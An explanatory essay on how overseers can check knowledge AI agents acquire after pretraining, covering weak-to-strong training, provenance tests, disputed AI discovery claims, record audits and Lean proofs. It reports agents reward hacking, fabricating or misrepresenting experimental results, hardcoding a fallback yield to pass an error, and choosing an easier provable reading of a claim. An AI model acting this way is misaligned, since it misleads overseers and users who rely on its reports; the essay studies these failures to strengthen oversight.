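# Overseeing what AI models learn after pretraining

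## What weak-to-strong training draws on, and what is missing when knowledge is new

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, learn in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text or other data, and its weights (the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output) come to store a great deal of information about whatever the data describe. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions or does one particular job well. Some systems also continue training after release. Developers can connect a model to tools to make an AI agent, which can act over many steps and can run programs, query databases or operate laboratory equipment. Fine-tuning, tool use and training after release can all give a system facts that were not in its pretraining data. Acquired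 knowledge is what a system learns after pretraining, whether from experiments, tools, users or further training.

An overseer, which may be a person, a team or a weaker AI model, then has to decide whether to believe such a fact and act on it. For example, a chemical company might let an AI agent run an automated laboratory. The agent screens 1,000 additives for one of the company's reactions and reports that one of them raises the yield. The company has to decide whether to change its process, but no paper, patent or database contains this fact.

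Much of the research on how weak supervisors can oversee strong models deals with a different case, in which the strong model already represents the answer and the difficulty is eliciting it. The best-known method is weak-to-strong training, which fine-tunes a stronger model on labels from a weaker supervisor in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. Whether this method can help the chemical company depends on why the stronger model does better than its supervisor.

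### The 2023 experiments and what came after

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study how humans might supervise models more capable than themselves. They had no such models, so at OpenAI they built a stand-in, with a small model in the human's place. Their set-up has three steps. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels for some task and had it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those flawed labels. Then, for comparison, they fine-tuned a large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for what the student could have reached. The measure that came out of this is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

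PGR = (student's performance − weak supervisor's performance) / (ceiling performance − weak supervisor's performance)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the ceiling model 80% and the student 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling model has a PGR of 1.

The 2023 results, on models from the GPT-4 family, were encouraging but uneven. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median was about 25%, but it rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when supervisor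 and student were close in size. The worst results came from reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of several chatbot answers a person would prefer. Students there usually recovered about 10% of the gap. Of the three settings, this is the closest to real oversight, since developers use reward models to train their chatbots.

PGR has since risen a great deal, at least in one experiment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* compares human researchers with AI agents on a task using two small open models from the Qwen family. Two researchers spent seven days on the most promising published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97 on a chat dataset. The agents were nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. In its fuller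 account, Anthropic reports that the agents also engaged in reward hacking, scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture, in ways its researchers had not anticipated. Anthropic describes a general solution as still to be found, and according to the headline of The Decoder's article, the gains vanished in production. The 0.97 is therefore best read as a result about one pair of models and one benchmark.

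A more basic problem with PGR is that nobody can compute it for the additive. The ceiling model must be trained on correct labels, and all three scores must be measured against them. Here the correct labels would be the true yields, which the company is trying to find out.

### Why anyone expected it to work

A student trained on flawed labels could learn the flaws. Burns and colleagues expected it to do better because a pretrained model should already have good internal representations of the tasks people care about. The supervisor would then need only to "elicit what the strong model already knows". Elicitation here means getting a model to report or use what it already represents, and latent knowledge is information a model represents internally but does not necessarily state. On this view, the weak labels specify the task, and the student's skill at it comes from pretraining.

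In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) wanted GPT-3.5 to answer questions in the voice of a pirate, using a much smaller model, Falcon 7B, as the weak supervisor. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in good pirate style that it was John Wayne. When GPT-3.5 was given a handful of Falcon's answers as examples and asked the same question, it kept the style but named the right actor, Paul Newman. It got the style from Falcon's weak labels and the fact from its own pretraining. It could not have corrected Falcon this way on a question about the 1,000 additives, because its pretraining did not cover them.

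Burns and colleagues found signs of the same thing in their own models. For the largest ones, putting five worked examples in the prompt did about as well on many tasks as fine-tuning, so the knowledge was easy to elicit. They also fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that read an answer off a model's internal activations. Probes trained on correct labels scored 72% on average, against 82% for full fine-tuning on the same labels. When they fine-tuned the model on the weak labels before fitting the probes, the score rose to 78%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read off, which is hard to explain unless the model already had most of what it needed.

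If students draw on pretraining, weak-to-strong training should fail on a model that has had little of it. The most direct evidence comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* using snapshots saved during the pretraining of two open models, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each snapshot to judge which chatbot answers are more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor. The early snapshots, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did poorly and essentially failed to surpass their supervisor. Later ones did surpass it, and then performance levelled off. How well a linear probe could read the relevant concept from a snapshot predicted the outcome better than the snapshot's pretraining loss did.

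Some of this dependence results from the design, since Yao and colleagues trained only a final linear layer on top of frozen features, so the model could draw only on those features. They tested only two kinds of judgement, and they note that other theorists have derived weak-to-strong gains without pretraining under special assumptions. Still, the finding fits the elicitation account well for typical language models.

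Burns and colleagues themselves warned of a problem with that account, which they called pretraining leakage. The pretraining data contain human-level answers to the test tasks, or something close to them, which makes elicitation look easier than it will be. One of their 22 tasks uses simple science questions, and they thought it highly likely that the pretraining text included similar ones. A future model's most important abilities might come from trial and error, with no human example to imitate, and might be harder to elicit. They did get a positive result when AlexNet supervised DINO, an image model pretrained without labels, though DINO had still seen a great many images. A fact like the additive's is the extreme case because there is no pretraining leakage at all.

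### The misfit bound

The dependence on what the student can represent also has an exact form. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat a model as two parts. One is a fixed representation, the features that the pretrained network computes from an input. The other is a simple function on top, which fine-tuning chooses from some allowed set, for instance all weighted sums of the features. The set must be convex, meaning that the average of any two allowed functions is also allowed. They measure all errors as mean squared differences over the data, and they call the difference between the trained student and the weak supervisor the misfit. Their first theorem then states that if some allowed function matches the truth exactly,

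student's error ≤ weak supervisor's error − misfit.

The proof uses school geometry. Training picks the allowed function nearest to the weak labels, so the student is the projection of the weak labels onto the allowed set. If the truth also lies in that set, the lines from the student to the weak labels and from the student to the truth meet at a right angle or a wider one. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the weak labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. In this setting, the student's squared error is therefore lower than the supervisor's by at least the squared distance between the student and the weak labels, which measures how much they disagree.

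Suppose the weak supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12. The student's error is then at most 0.18, an improvement that doesn't require correct labels.

Now suppose the truth lies outside the allowed set, and the nearest function the student can express is 0.25 away from it. Charikar and colleagues cover this case with a second theorem, which adds an error term that grows with the square root of that distance (and further terms for finite data, which a large enough sample makes negligible). Their appendix spells the term out. With D for the distance from the truth to the nearest allowed function, F for the weak supervisor's error and A for the distance between the trained student and that nearest function, it is

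2D + 2√(DF) + 2√(AD).

With D = 0.25 and F = 0.30, the first two parts alone come to 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05. This raises the upper bound on the student's error from 0.18 to at least 1.23, about four times the supervisor's error. The ordinary triangle inequality, applied to the same 0.30 and 0.12, already gives a tighter bound of 0.80. No choice of labels can bring the student's error below 0.25, because no function it can express is closer to the truth than that. At best, the student improves on its supervisor by 0.05, and it may well do worse.

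The overseer can always measure the misfit by comparing the student's outputs with the weak labels, but she cannot measure D without knowing the truth. She therefore cannot tell whether a misfit of 0.12 is all improvement or mostly noise.

In some of their tests of the theory on real data, Charikar and colleagues trained MolBERT, a network pretrained on molecules, to predict properties such as solubility from the labels of much smaller networks. The student's gain over its supervisor tracked the misfit closely, but the bound itself was less accurate. On one solubility dataset, the weak error minus the misfit was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and the student's true error was 1.39. Charikar and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra terms are not negligible in practice.

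Another of their experiments matters more for new knowledge. They normally pretrained an eight-layer network as the strong model and a two-layer network as the weak one, on 10 tasks with 2,000 samples each. When they cut this to 5 tasks with 250 samples, the smaller network learned the better representation, and the eight-layer student's disagreement with its supervisor now measured how much the student had lost. Which model counts as strong therefore depends on which has the better representation of the subject. A frontier model is strong on most of published chemistry, but in an area where nobody has published, it may be like the eight-layer network with too little data.

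Later theory extends the result but keeps its condition. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the misfit account to classification. For non-convex sets, they get a similar result with an added error that shrinks as the student combines more models. Somerstep and colleagues disagree with this work about plain fine-tuning. In their model, it mostly teaches the student the supervisor's mistakes, and only re-answering, as in the pirate example, avoids them. But their proof also requires the target to lie within a mixture of concepts that the pretrained model already contains.

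All this holds the representation fixed, but real fine-tuning changes it, so a student could perhaps grow the feature it lacks. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses two-layer networks in which the student's features do change. Each task in the model depends on one direction in the space of inputs. The paper proves that the student finds this direction in a number of training steps that grows roughly as s to the power 3/2, where s is the dimension of a small subspace that contains the direction. The number of steps does not depend on the size of the full input space. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a subspace of 128, the neurons that met the theorem's starting conditions reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect.

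But they assume that pretraining has already found the subspace. The student starts inside it, and nearly all its training inputs come from it, so the labels carry almost no information about anything outside. The supervisor must also already point almost exactly in the right direction, and the theorem guarantees the student's alignment only to within an error that includes the supervisor's own. The student's advantage over its supervisor in this result is that it learns the task while keeping other abilities the supervisor never had. The theorem is about elicitation, and it does not apply to the additive, because the model may lack the relevant subspace and the chemist who would supply the labels does not know the answer either.

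A model may be able to represent a fact that appears in no text. MolBERT's features came from pretraining on molecules, yet they supported useful predictions of solubility. Similarly, a language model may have absorbed enough chemistry to guess which additives are worth trying, and weak-to-strong training might improve the guess. The bound depends on the distance D, which can be small even when a result is new to the literature. However, the bound applies to the average error, and the company wants to know about one additive. A mean squared error of 0.18 over 1,000 additives could come from a squared error of 180 on one of them and none on the rest.

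### Where acquired knowledge sits

Before the agent runs the reaction with the successful additive, the yield isn't recorded anywhere and no model represents it. Elicitation can at best produce a forecast, and only an experiment can establish the actual yield.

After the run, the measured yield appears in the agent's context, the text the model processes in the current session, which includes its instructions, its tools' output and what it has written so far. Weak-to-strong training is of little use here because an overseer can read the context directly if the company saves it. The model loses the context when the session ends, so agents often write their results to notes, files or a database to read in later sessions. People can read these too, but they contain only what the agent recorded. For example, a file may say only that the additive works, and omit the temperatures, the failed runs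 and the reading that looked odd.

The company might then fine-tune the model on its laboratory's results, which would put the fact into the updated weights, where nobody can read it directly. Of the four places, this is the only one where elicitation in Burns and colleagues' sense becomes relevant again, but the conditions are less favourable than in their experiments. Pretraining text is likely to cover a school science fact many times and from many angles. The model may have learned about the additive from a few training examples, and if the agent misread its instruments, the model learned an error. Even perfect elicitation would then recover that error, because elicitation brings out what a model represents and doesn't check whether the laboratory result was right.

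How to oversee a claim therefore depends on where the model got it, which an overseer should find out early. A model that answers a question about the additive may be reading the measurement from its context, repeating an old note, drawing on its weights, or guessing from general chemistry because nobody ever ran the experiment, and the answers can look identical.

### Two different gaps

The company's position also differs from the 2023 experiments in what the overseer lacks. In those experiments, the overseer was a small model with an ability gap. It was given the same questions as the large model, and so had the same evidence, but was worse at using it. The company's chemist instead has an information gap. She has read yield tables for years and could tell a good result from a bad one in minutes, but she was not in the laboratory and has seen only a sentence in a report, so she lacks the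 evidence to judge the claim.

Weak-to-strong training addresses the ability gap. Using it with the chemist would mean training a model to improve on her guesses about additives whose results she has not seen, when it would make more sense to show her the results.

The two gaps often occur together. If the agent backs its claim with a long simulation of how the additive acts on the catalyst, the chemist may lack the files and also be unable to follow them if she gets them. An information gap can also persist because there is too much to read. The raw output of 1,000 runs is of limited help to someone with an afternoon to spend on it. The distinction matters because a remedy for one gap can leave the other in place. Hiring a better chemist does not help if nobody kept the instrument files, and a manager who cannot read a chromatogram needs more than a complete set of files. In the additive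 case, as it stands, the company's own staff could interpret the missing evidence, and asking the agent for it takes very little effort.

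## Tracing a claim to the evidence behind it

Suppose the chemist asks, and the agent sends back a yield table with a short explanation of why the additive should work. She does not know whether the claim came from an experiment, from pretraining or from a memo that a colleague uploaded. If it came from pretraining, there is a source that she can find and judge. If it came from the memo, the agent's agreement with her colleague adds no evidence, because the agent is repeating the colleague's opinion. If the agent ran the experiment, there should be a record, meaning the logs, code, raw data and notes that a system produces while it works.

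### Four tests of origin

The easiest test is to search for earlier publications of the claim. Someone other than the agent should do the search, and it has to cover patents, theses, preprints and data files as well as journal papers. A match shows that the agent could have taken the claim from a text, though it may still have reached it independently. Finding no match is weak evidence that the claim is new, because earlier work may be unpublished or use a different name, or the parts of the idea may be spread across several papers.

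If the search does find something, the overseer can compare its date with the model's training cutoff, the date when its pretraining data end. A text that first appeared after the cutoff cannot have been in the pretraining data, but it could still have reached the system through later fine-tuning. An agent with web access can also read a paper on the day it is published. Private material has no publication date to compare.

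Next, if somebody kept the old weights, the overseer can query a frozen copy of the model from before the experiments, without access to the notes, the tools or the web. The chemist would describe the reaction and have the copy rank the 1,000 additives several times, wording the request differently each time. If the winning additive usually lands around 400th, general chemistry probably does not explain the agent's claim. If it lands in the top ten every time, the agent could have predicted this result without the experiments, and she should check more carefully that it reported a measurement and not a prediction. A low rank does not prove that the model lacked the information, since a model can represent information that a particular question fails to elicit.

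The last test is to remove the notes or data and check whether the agent still makes the claim. The chemist reruns the agent's final analysis without the yield file. If the agent still names the same additive with the same confidence, it did not need the measurement. She can also swap the best additive's yield with that of an unremarkable one and check whether the conclusion changes to match. If another agent's notes or the fine-tuned weights also contain the result, the agent will still make the claim without the file, even though the claim came from an experiment. If the claim does disappear, she has learned only that it depended on the file, and the numbers in the file may still be wrong or invented.

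Only someone who controls the system can use the frozen copy or run the removal test. Outsiders usually have to rely on publications and dates, and two public disputes show how much those can establish.

### The phage result and Google's co-scientist

In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating agents built on its Gemini models that proposes and ranks research hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it why so many bacterial species carry a certain family of mobile genetic elements, which are stretches of DNA that move between bacteria. His group had answered this question but not yet published the answer. The elements build their own protein shells, but to enter a new cell they need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. After years of work the group had found that the elements can use tails from different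 phages, which lets them enter different hosts. The co-scientist ranked this hypothesis first after about two days. Penadés told the BBC that he wrote to Google asking whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

Earlier publications explain a good part of this. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the group had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements spread by taking phage tails, and that the system had access to it. Penadés said that the pieces were already in print and that the system had put them together. Nobody has shown that the unpublished result leaked, and the remaining dispute is mostly about how big a step it was from the published work to the hypothesis. The training cutoff doesn't help settle this, because the co-scientist searches the literature as it works. Running it again without the 2023 paper would be more informative, since it would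 show how far the hypothesis falls in the ranking.

However large the step was, the co-scientist produced a forecast. People could believe it at once because the laboratory already had experiments that supported it. A company that received the same hypothesis without those experiments would have had a good idea that it still needed to test.

### The enzyme system credited to Claude

The more recent dispute concerns an announcement made on 23 September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude found the enzyme system autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Goel (2026) describes the search in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*. About 950 Claude agents spent about 21 hours on more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed about 3,500 candidates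 to 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to one of these enzymes, similar to those in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind much of today's gene editing. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for an earlier description. Anthropic named the system ART.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022 in large viruses called jumbo phages, and in 2023 a biotechnology company he advised filed a patent covering them. His group had used Claude for three years, and he had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript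 on the system. The New York Times reviewed messages, figures and other material from Mestre that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in his research. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them.

A search for earlier publications shows that the enzyme was already known, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes, but Anthropic claims novelty only for recognising the repeats and an extra protein of unknown function. Mestre says his group had found those too, more than a year earlier, but had not published them. Such a search could therefore have found no earlier report of them even though specialists knew about the system. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer who told the New York Times that he had discussed the system with Mestre for years, said many people in the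 field knew about it.

Mestre also points out that Claude supported its finding with raw data that his group had analysed a year before, and that the group had shared its analysis with Claude. The data came from a 2022 experiment that recorded the viral RNA in a microbe infected by jumbo phages. The overlap is suggestive but not strong evidence, and Mestre himself allows that it could be a coincidence. Anyone who wanted to know whether these phages make RNA from the repeats would look for an experiment of this kind, and there may not be many.

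Anthropic could run tests that outsiders cannot. It could ask the same model, without the databases, what lies next to these enzymes in jumbo phages. It could also repeat the search with different starting material, since its scientists gave the agents five example enzymes. According to The Irish Times, the scientists did not describe the precise prompts they had used. The prompts matter because Mestre's suspicion has shifted towards them. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he cannot demonstrate that Anthropic took his work, but considers it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

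As of early October 2026, there was no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's unpublished work, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, but outsiders had only the company's word that it had not. No journal had reviewed the result, and nobody knew what the system does. Publishing the prompts and the agents' logs would do much to settle how much people steered the search. The question about training data is harder and would probably need an outside audit.

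This matters even to someone who doesn't care who gets the credit and only wants to know whether the repeats are real. If the Copenhagen group and Claude found them independently, each finding supports the other, but if Mestre's drafts reached the model, the second finding adds much less. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the answer. Anthropic's scientists later did laboratory experiments which, according to Goel, showed that the repeats give rise to a series of distinct short RNAs.

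### Auditing the record

When a claim does come from the system's own experiments, the overseer next checks that source. She starts with the most important number, which for the additive is the reported yield. She looks for the run that produced it, with its time stamp and raw instrument file, and recalculates the yield from that file. Then she reads the code that is supposed to calculate the yield, because a program can print a plausible number without calculating it. For instance, to get past an error, an agent may write a line that sets the yield to 91% whenever the instrument file fails to load, then leave it in. Finally, she compares the number of runs the agent started with the number it reported. At least one log should be stored where the agent cannot edit it, such as in the instrument's own memory, because otherwise she can only check the agent's report against records the agent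 could have changed.

The number of runs matters because the best of many results can look good by luck. Suppose none of the 1,000 additives does anything, and measured yields vary around the usual value with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of the 1,000 results will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the usual value, an apparent gain of about 6.5 points. In a single planned test, luck would produce a gain that large less than once in 1,000 tries. The agent could therefore report a real result accurately and still mislead the company by leaving out the other 999 runs.

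Fault rates depend heavily on the system and the task. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), built from 201 machine-learning workshop topics, reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases, a figure that combines invented results with merely unsound ones. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) tested a system that writes whole papers and found that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors, while some of the others gave flawed or misleading results. Both studies used agents that are now well out of date, but *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers work up to June 2026, still concludes that frontier models fabricate results under pressure and miss hidden errors. It also points out that generated code can run without errors while carrying out the wrong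 algorithm, which an overseer won't notice if she only checks that the program finishes.

Whether anyone catches such faults depends on what they can see. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open AI research systems for problems such as data leakage and picking the best result after the fact, and found these far easier to detect with logs and code than from the finished paper alone. Developers often release too little for such checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public material on 24 runnable systems. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The share reporting any method of checking novelty was also 38%, though the two people who classified the systems agreed less often on this item. By contrast,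 an older line of work that included Adam, a robot that ran yeast experiments in the 2000s, logged hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form from the start.

The other obstacle is volume. According to Kong and colleagues, one system generates papers for about $15 each, and paying an expert to trace every number in one will cost far more. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) present a tool that can help experts choose which papers to audit. It maps 103 papers from a single automated research system, using their texts and an automated reviewer's comments, and highlights recurring weaknesses such as poor baseline comparisons. But it works from papers and reviews, so an invented number in a well-written paper would probably go undetected, and Pal and Mueller say explicitly that the tool does not validate claims.

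### Clean records and bad conclusions

An audit can also find no problems when the conclusion is wrong. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. The study gave agents the central research question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. This also deals with the problem of origin, because the agents could not find the papers' findings on the web or remember them from training. The researchers who wrote the two papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

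One question was about how language models' personas are structured and how controllable they are. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional compute credits and full web access. It could delegate work to subagents and send drafts to several AI reviewers.

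The agents did all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Both graders found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the detector project, the agent dismissed all six approaches it considered within the first fourteen hours, after small tests on data it had artificially altered. With about 110 hours left, it settled on the claim that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this step "a huge leap".

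Kirgis and colleagues then audited the record, reading the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion, although before the runs 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted cherry-picking or similar abuse of statistics. If anything, the agents gave up their more marketable claims too readily. They also supplied code to reproduce every result. The researchers did find five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had been instructed to double-check the subagents' work and caught all five before the final drafts. Without that instruction, some of these results might well have ended up in the papers.

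So the numbers were accurate, but the experiments could not support the agent's conclusions. The agents' own AI reviewers had noticed this. One wrote that a null result from six hand-designed statistics did not establish the general claim, which is close to Nguyen's objection. But the reviewers listed such points among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues identify five causes of failure: poor judgement of what counts as good research, uncreative responses to problems, failure to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and drift away from instructions. Checking whether each number matches a run would not reveal any of these.

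They repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software to see whether the set-up had caused the problems. This agent did use data with real shifts, and it reported a negative finding honestly. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and again ran experiments too small to settle the question.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, as they disclose. The agents also had to deliver a paper and could not simply report failure, which may have pushed the detector agent towards its sweeping negative claim. These are good reasons not to treat the scores as a measure of AI's research ability. They matter less for the narrower point about audits,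 because any reader can see the gap between the detector agent's evidence and its conclusion.

For the chemist, a clean audit would mean that the agent really did run the reaction with the additive and really did get the yield it reported. She would still have to ask whether one run at one temperature is enough to change a factory process, and that takes her knowledge of chemistry. How much of this tracing she can do at all depends on where the knowledge now sits:

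| Where the knowledge sits | Checks that remain open | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from pretraining | Search for the source; compare dates with the training cutoff; ask a frozen copy without tools | The source may be wrong, or scattered over several texts |
| Material that people supplied | Read the prompts and uploads; ask who wrote them; rerun without them | Hints that nobody logged |
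| Context of the current session | Save and read it; match numbers to raw files; remove or swap data | Results that the agent invented before writing them down |
| Notes, files or a database | Compare with the original logs; count unreported runs; rerun without the notes | Details that the agent never recorded |
| Weights updated after the experiments | Inspect the training examples; compare with a copy from before the update | Errors in the examples; knowledge that questions fail to elicit |
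| Nowhere yet, because the claim is a forecast | Run the experiment | Nothing to trace until someone runs it |

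## Testing a result directly with proofs, programs and predictions

The chemist does not need the agent's record if she can test the additive herself. The agent took 1,000 runs to find it, but she can run the reaction a few times with the additive and a few times without, and have a first answer the same day. Many results are easier to check than to find. A computer may need years to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but anyone who has the factors can check them in a moment by multiplying them. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) recommends that, wherever possible, an untrusted system do the search and a small trusted program check what it finds. A mistake in the search may then waste time, but the checker will still reject a false result.

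### When checking costs more than discovering

Checking a claim is easy when a single example can settle it. If the agent had reported that none of the 1,000 additives works, the chemist would have to repeat the whole screen to be sure. Claims about rare events can take even more work to check. Suppose the agent also says that the additive it found never causes a dangerous rise in pressure. The chemist would need about 30,000 runs without such a rise, thirty times as many as in the original screen, to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

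Some mathematical results also take a lot of work to check. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the proof runs to 1,147 pages, and OpenAI is keeping it unpublished while a committee of five physicists tries to establish whether it is correct. Even quick checks add up when there are many claims to check. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, argue that the work of re-checking results now limits AI-assisted research more than the ability to produce them.

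A test that is easy to run can also test the wrong thing. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim a person makes from the artefact a computer checks, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script. A reliable tool checks the artefact correctly, but the artefact may not match the claim.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. The user writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. All the cases below use a proof assistant called Lean. Once Lean accepts a proof, the overseer can rely on the formal statement even if she can't follow the argument, which makes proof assistants an unusually good remedy for an ability gap. She still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what the system claimed.

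Eigner and colleagues give the example of a text claiming that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x of 0 or more, is 0.37. The function peaks at x = 1, where its value is 1/e, or about 0.3679. The claim is false if 0.37 means exactly 37/100, and true if it is a rounded figure for something between 0.365 and 0.375. Lean accepted a proof of each result. Only the text's author knows which reading she meant, and a system that needs an accepted proof could choose the one it can prove.

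Formal statements can also contain mistakes. In 2022 a reader noticed that an example theorem published by OpenAI had an f where it needed a g. Polu (2022), who worked on the project, replied that the mistake made the theorem much easier than the original problem, although the proof was still valid for the statement as written. In the worst case, a mistake makes the assumptions contradict each other, so any conclusion can be proved from them.

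A Lean proof is also weak evidence that the written argument accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorization instead, and Lean accepted the result.

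Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and released a Lean version with the paper. In one estimate, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes it a weaker result. Elsewhere both the bound and its proof differ. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Once mathematicians have carefully read the Lean version's final statement, readers can therefore probably rely on it to know whether the theorem is true, but they still have to check any step they want to reuse from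 the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text, and that this problem is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a question no program can answer in general. This is a worst-case result, and a mathematician can often read a short formal statement without trouble, but it means a person has to take responsibility for whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. Eigner and colleagues suggest settling the wording of the claim before any tool runs, then translating the formal statement literally back into ordinary language and comparing it with the original. They also change one assumption at a time and run the check again. If the proof still passes without an assumption that ought to matter, it never used that assumption. They have not yet measured how many mismatches these steps catch.

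### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) gives the number as 722, while Eigner and colleagues give 719, probably because OpenAI withdrew three the next day. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, and about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

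The withdrawals came from a sign error. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation.

Outside checking has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he is concerned about the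 results that have no Lean proof, which make up more than half of the total.

One of the best-known results is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. As of late November, nobody had verified the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his own work, but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. If the proof is wrong, the error could spread to work that depends on it, as the sign error did.

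Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Leech and colleagues put the number of problems posed at about 4,000. The failures matter a great deal for results without a faithful Lean proof, but not for results with one, because such a proof is correct however many attempts came before it. Suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and produces a convincing false proof for 2% of the rest. That adds 74 false results, so about one in five of the published results would be wrong.

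### Programs and hidden tests

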